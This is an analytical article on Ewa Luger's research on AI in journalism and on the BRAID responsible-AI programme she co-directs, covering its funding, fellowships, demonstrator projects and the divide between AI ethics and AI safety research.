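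Fourteen interviews cannot establish how common guesswork was across the BBC, let alone in other newsrooms. Rhianne Jones was also studying her own employer, which may have helped with access, although the findings are unflattering to the BBC. Independent research offers some support. Cools interviewed 22 experts in 2023 for *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* and found a gap between the BBC's principles on transparency and explainability and its practice. That matches the low institutional readiness Luger and Jones reported in *Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI) Catalyser Project* (2022). Evidence on what journalists themselves know is scarcer. *I know but I Imagine… Algorithmic Stories on the Borderline of Journalism* later listed the 2022 study as one of only three exceptions.

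When ICE-AI was starting, Luger told Data-Driven Innovation that it would cover the audience's understanding as well as the journalists'. Doctoral students she supervised worked on parts of this. Auste Simkute worked on making algorithmic decisions in the media intelligible to the people they affect. With BBC staff, Luger also supervised a project on how readers of personalised news could have more say in what they see.

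### When the failures stop showing

A follow-up project with the BBC ran from October 2022 to March 2023. The University of Edinburgh describes plans for six workshops in which technologists and journalists would discuss imagined futures for AI in news, and for work on the BBC's guidelines. Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones turned the approach into a resource pack for other newsrooms. The university lists no evaluation of whether the journalists understood AI better afterwards among the project's outputs.

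ChatGPT appeared during the project, four days after the BBC study came out. In June 2023 the three researchers published *Generative AI & Journalism*, a short review of the risks for newsroom leaders (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2023). It drew on existing research and on workshops, interviews and focus groups at the BBC. The researchers deliberately left out the technology's benefits, so the review is not a balanced assessment.

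The review describes a wider gulf of evaluation than Siri's users faced. Siri's failures were easy to spot because a page of search results appeared or nothing happened, but ChatGPT wrote its mistakes in the same confident prose as its correct answers. In one of the review's examples, ChatGPT invented a *Guardian* article, and the journalist it named as the author found the reference plausible enough to check whether he had written it, so an ordinary reader had little chance of spotting the error.

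Jones and colleagues also warned that journalists who treat such systems as human overestimate them and rely on them too much. They objected to words like "knows" and "believes" for this reason. Luger had seen something similar in 2015, when the less technical users gave Siri a gender and credited it with sarcasm. The three researchers also worried that a newsroom that distrusts all AI will miss safe and helpful uses.

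The review's claim that language models cannot reliably provide sources is dated, since current assistants can search the web and link to the pages they use. A link narrows the gulf of evaluation only for someone who opens it, and checking takes time. Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, tried using GPT-3 to write fact boxes and found so many invented figures and false connections that editing the boxes took longer than writing them by hand. In 2015, Siri's users had likewise gone back to typing when talking to the phone no longer saved them time.

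## Responsible AI: co-directing BRAID with Shannon Vallor

Luger's own studies each dealt with one kind of system, such as a voice assistant or newsroom software. BRAID, the programme she has co-directed since 2022, funds other researchers to work on AI in fields from policing to live music. Its premise is that useful knowledge about AI already exists but often doesn't reach the people who build, buy and regulate it.

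### What counts as responsible AI

AHRC, part of the larger public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), funds BRAID. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* defines responsible AI as the practice of developing and using AI in ways that address ethical concerns and minimise the risk of negative consequences, which almost every company would claim to do.

Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, trace the term "responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and consulting firms adopted it for their work on fairness, privacy and safety. BRAID published this history in June 2025, but Luger did not co-write it. Tollon and Vallor find that people now use the term for a field of research, a goal of government or company policy, a type of product, and a community of people with a stake in AI. They also warn of "ethics-washing", in which a company uses the label to cover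 up bad practice.

The programme's full name, Bridging Responsible AI Divides, refers to divides between academic, industry, policy and regulatory work. Suppose a bank's software refuses somebody a loan. A philosopher may have written about who should answer for that decision, but the bank's engineers have probably never read her work, and the regulator needs a rule it can enforce. BRAID also tries to bring in the arts and humanities because, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *AI, Arts and humanities research, and BRAID Fellowships*, they have methods for interpreting human experience and culture that people working on AI tend to undervalue.

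Vallor holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at Edinburgh and directs the university's Centre for Technomoral Futures. She is the principal investigator on the original grant and Luger is a co-investigator, but both have the title of programme director. Their backgrounds complement each other, since Vallor works on what people owe one another and Luger on how people use and design systems.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, helps the directors set research priorities. The BBC's research and development department contributes researchers and hosted two of the first fellows.

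### From £3.5 million to £15.9 million

When AHRC appointed the directors in 2022, the programme was called "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem" and was worth £3.5 million over three years, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures. Edinburgh Innovations' profile of Vallor, *Ensuring Responsible Governance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, gives the same figures and mentions GPT-4, so it dates from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, or later. By May 2024 the programme had £15.9 million over six years, according to Edinburgh Innovations' *Partnerships to build collaborative and creative AI futures* (2024). Its budget had more than quadrupled in little over a year.

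BRAID's end date has probably moved again. The Institute for Design Informatics' *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)* gives 30 November 2028, almost exactly six years after the start. UKRI gives May 2029 on a page it updated in October 2026. UKRI's date is the better answer because it is more recent and UKRI controls the money, although UKRI still calls BRAID a six-year programme.

The table lists the main awards. The figure for the policy fellowships is the total of the seven grants in the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* (2025). The figure for the demonstrators is a maximum, because UKRI capped each project's cost at £1.1 million and offered to pay 80% of it (*BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators*).

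| Award | Number | Duration | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping projects | 10 | Six months from February 2024 | £2.2 million |
| First fellowships | 17 | Up to 18 months | £2.4 million |
| Policy fellowships with the British Academy | 7 | 12 months | About £640,000 |
| Demonstrators | 3 | Three years from January 2025 | Up to £2.64 million |
| UK–US projects | 7 | Up to two years from 2025 | – |
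| *Tipping Point* artworks | 7 | Shown in August 2025 | – |

The awards whose amounts are known total less than £8 million, about half the budget. The rest presumably covers the UK–US projects, the artworks, any later fellowships and more than six years of running costs.

### Scoping projects and fellows

The scoping projects worked out what responsible AI would mean in sectors including education, policing and the creative industries. One of them, CREAATIF, suggested that generative AI may already be doing British creative workers more harm than good.

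BRAID's fellowships paired academics with organisations outside universities. In the 2023 call, partners such as the BBC, Microsoft and Ikea set problems for researchers, and academics could also propose their own problem and bring a partner. A partner that sets the problem has a reason to listen to the researcher, but it can also choose which questions the researcher asks about it.

The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* lists BRAID's first 17 fellows. Only five worked with companies, three of them with Microsoft Research, one with Adobe and one with Datamind Audio. Most of the others joined public bodies, charities or cultural institutions, including Arts Council England and Kew Gardens. Those organisations mainly use AI or campaign about it, so the fellows there were more likely to change how people buy and use AI than how engineers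 build it. Five of the 17 came from Edinburgh, which leads the programme.

UKRI counted 25 fellowships by October 2026. The total probably includes the seven policy fellowships, which place researchers in government departments and regulators for a year. A photo caption in the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh academics help expand responsible AI fellowship programme in UK Government* calls Luger and Vallor "Innovation Fellows", but neither is among the seven policy fellows named by the British Academy. They direct the programme that formed the partnership with the Academy.

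In August 2025 BRAID showed seven commissioned artworks, ranging from digital installations to sculpture, in *Tipping Point*, an exhibition at the Edinburgh Art Festival and the Fringe. One of BRAID's stated aims is a more honest and diverse public conversation about AI, and the exhibition was the part of its programme most likely to reach people who would never read a policy paper.

### Dancers and motion capture

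The demonstrators are the programme's most direct attempt to change AI itself. AHRC required each team to test a practice or tool in a real setting, evaluate it, and work with at least two non-university partners. One of the three teams is looking for ways to credit and pay musicians for live performances, and another, led from Bath Spa University, is studying AI's effects on the environment.

The third, led from the University of Nottingham, concerns the use of AI in making, archiving and restaging artworks. Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects* describes one part of it, in which Marco Gillies and his doctoral student Clarice Hilton work with disabled dancers. The dancers use virtual reality and motion capture, which turns a performer's movements into data. Such systems are often designed for a standard body, for example one with two arms and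 two legs that move in the usual way, and may incorrectly track a dancer who uses a wheelchair.

The technologists and dancers will make an interactive performance together and record where the technology fails. They will also develop practical and emotional support for dancers when the technology does not work for them. This is a good case for BRAID's approach, because the dancers can find a wrong assumption that an engineer testing the system on his own body would miss. But dancers elsewhere would notice a difference only after the companies that make motion-capture software acted on the findings.

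### Luger's case against relying on engineers

When BRAID announced its first fellows in May 2024, Luger said she hoped for "a genuine embedding of arts and humanities knowledge" in how people think about, develop and deploy AI. She and Vallor had argued for this at greater length the previous autumn, before the UK government hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government had also set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed" to study the most advanced models.

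In *A shrinking path to safety*, Vallor and Luger (2023) agreed that the government needed these experts but argued that they would not be enough. They noted that engineers had designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that women died in car crashes at much higher rates. They also cited the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen. During the Covid pandemic, it often failed to detect dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin.

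These are serious failures, but they don't quite prove the point. In both cases the makers needed somebody to ask who was missing from the tests, and a doctor or a statistician could have done so. Vallor and Luger also wrote that the most effective safety tools had been developed "almost entirely" by interdisciplinary teams, but they gave no count to support this large claim.

Their other argument is better. They asked whose values the government meant when it said it wanted to keep advanced AI in line with "our values and intentions", who decides that a system is "low risk", and whether safety should come before justice or civil liberty. Engineers can test whether a model follows a rule, but not whether the rule is fair. Philosophers can help with that question, though in a democracy they have no more right than engineers to settle it.

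The Edinburgh Futures Institute post also mentions a practical alternative, BRAID's work earlier in 2023 with the culture ministry and officials from the government's Office for AI. BRAID gave policymakers research on the risks of generative AI, its effects on the creative sector and the history of technology regulation.

In an earlier interview with Data-Driven Innovation, Luger said she hoped ethicists would become unnecessary, because the aim of anyone with a social agenda is "to do yourself out of a job". She also said she was proudest when someone outside academia used her work. By these standards, a fellowship succeeds only if the host organisation keeps using what it learned after the fellow leaves.

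### A strategy in Ukraine

Macapagal (2026), in *BRAID research project shapes new AI strategy at Ukraine's National Public Broadcasting*, reported on 26 November that BRAID-funded research had influenced the AI strategy of Suspilne, Ukraine's independent public broadcaster. The research was most likely by Kate Wright, a media scholar at Edinburgh. Hers was the only one of the first 17 fellowships on international public media, and her partner was the Public Media Alliance.

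Suspilne's *AI Strategy* (2026), which its managing board approved on 3 August, makes a named member of staff responsible for everything produced with AI and rules out publishing AI-generated news except to show or explain it. The broadcaster also plans to build many of its own tools. Employees submit ideas, and an AI agent checks them against six criteria, including whether Suspilne can manage the ethical, editorial and security risks. Managers then review each idea before anyone builds a prototype. If BRAID's research helped shape that procedure, it has affected how an organisation builds AI as well as how it uses AI.

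It is hard to say how much the fellowship helped. Macapagal was writing for the institute that hosts BRAID. When Suspilne announced the strategy, it credited the European Union's financial support and did not mention BRAID. The strategy's lead author, Sophia Krauel, thanked the staff and DW Akademie, the training arm of Germany's international broadcaster. Many public broadcasters have similar principles, so the fellowship's contribution can't be identified from the strategy's text.

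The principles also leave room for argument. Suspilne says it is giving low priority to products that show AI output directly to audiences, because errors could damage trust. Yet one of its two flagship products for the first year is "Ask Suspilne", an agent that will write answers to questions about the news. The agent will draw on Suspilne's own journalism, and Suspilne promises human oversight and careful testing. But its staff will have to decide how the agent's answers differ from the AI-generated news texts they have ruled out.

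### Knowledge or incentives

There is even less evidence that research in the humanities changes how large companies build AI. Tollon and Vallor point to influential work that crossed disciplines, such as *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that facial recognition performed worse on women and on people with darker skin, and worst on darker-skinned women. But Buolamwini and Gebru were computer scientists measuring error rates, so their study is better evidence for including a wider range of people in AI research than for including the humanities.

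Another difficulty with bridging is that it assumes developers behave badly because they lack knowledge, when they may have reasons to ignore it. Tollon and Vallor list Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter among the companies that closed responsible AI teams during the race to sell generative AI. (Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.) These companies already employed the experts BRAID wants them to listen to, and let them go or moved them to other work.

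Tollon and Vallor largely concede this. One of their seven lessons from the field's history is that good intentions are not enough. They write that if a company promotes managers for getting products out quickly, the team's ethical intentions will not prevent harm. They want organisations to reward responsible work and be held accountable when it is missing.

BRAID has a better chance of changing companies' incentives through the fellows it places with regulators than through promotions, which it doesn't control, because regulators can penalise careless work. Two of the policy fellows work on AI regulation and auditing with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings several UK regulators together. The demonstrators should provide firmer evidence on whether the methods work, but they run until about the start of 2028.

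### Ethics and safety

BRAID's aims mention other divides, but not the one between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers mostly study existing harms, such as discrimination by automated decisions. AI safety researchers mostly try to prevent advanced systems from failing, being misused or escaping human control. The two groups compete for money and attention, and some members of each think the other is working on the wrong problem.

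In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged". They found that 72 of the remaining 163 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without dealing with the tensions, 32 attacked the other field's position, and 59 did what they call critical bridging, working on shared problems while being open about disagreements.

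The 95.4% figure overstates the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scoring also gives that label to a paper that leaves out runaway AI only because its subject is biased hiring software. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check.

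Other evidence suggests a separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. The links between the two fields depended on a handful of people.

Tollon and Vallor give the closest thing to a reply from BRAID. They call the dispute one of the field's main public divisions and count both camps as part of responsible AI, since both want to reduce harm. They think the camps gained a new reason to cooperate in 2025, when the US and UK governments gave less priority to both safety research and present harms. But they also describe the risks that concern safety researchers as "speculative", which is unlikely to win many of those researchers over. Luger and Vallor had used the same word in 2023 about the summit's focus on future models.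 Models much more capable than those of 2023 are now ordinary tools, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used one, GPT-6 Luna, to sort their papers.

The 2023 post did raise a question the fields already have in common. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of the disengaged ones, and many were about whose values an AI system should follow. They covered engineering much less. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when conditions change or somebody attacks it, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

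BRAID is poorly placed to fill that gap, because AHRC required at least 51% of each demonstrator's subject matter to be in the arts and humanities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh might not object, since they think some disagreements between the fields are worth keeping and that forcing the two communities together could weaken both.

Two fellowships come closest to crossing the divide. Alex Taylor worked with Microsoft Research on red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and looked for a broader purpose for it than reducing harm. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, known for his work on responsible innovation, received £93,866 to spend a year with the government's AI Safety Institute. Vallor and Luger had wanted to open this kind of body to other disciplines. By the time the British Academy announced Stilgoe's award, the government had renamed the institute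 the AI Security Institute and, according to Tollon and Vallor, had dropped unfair bias from its remit.
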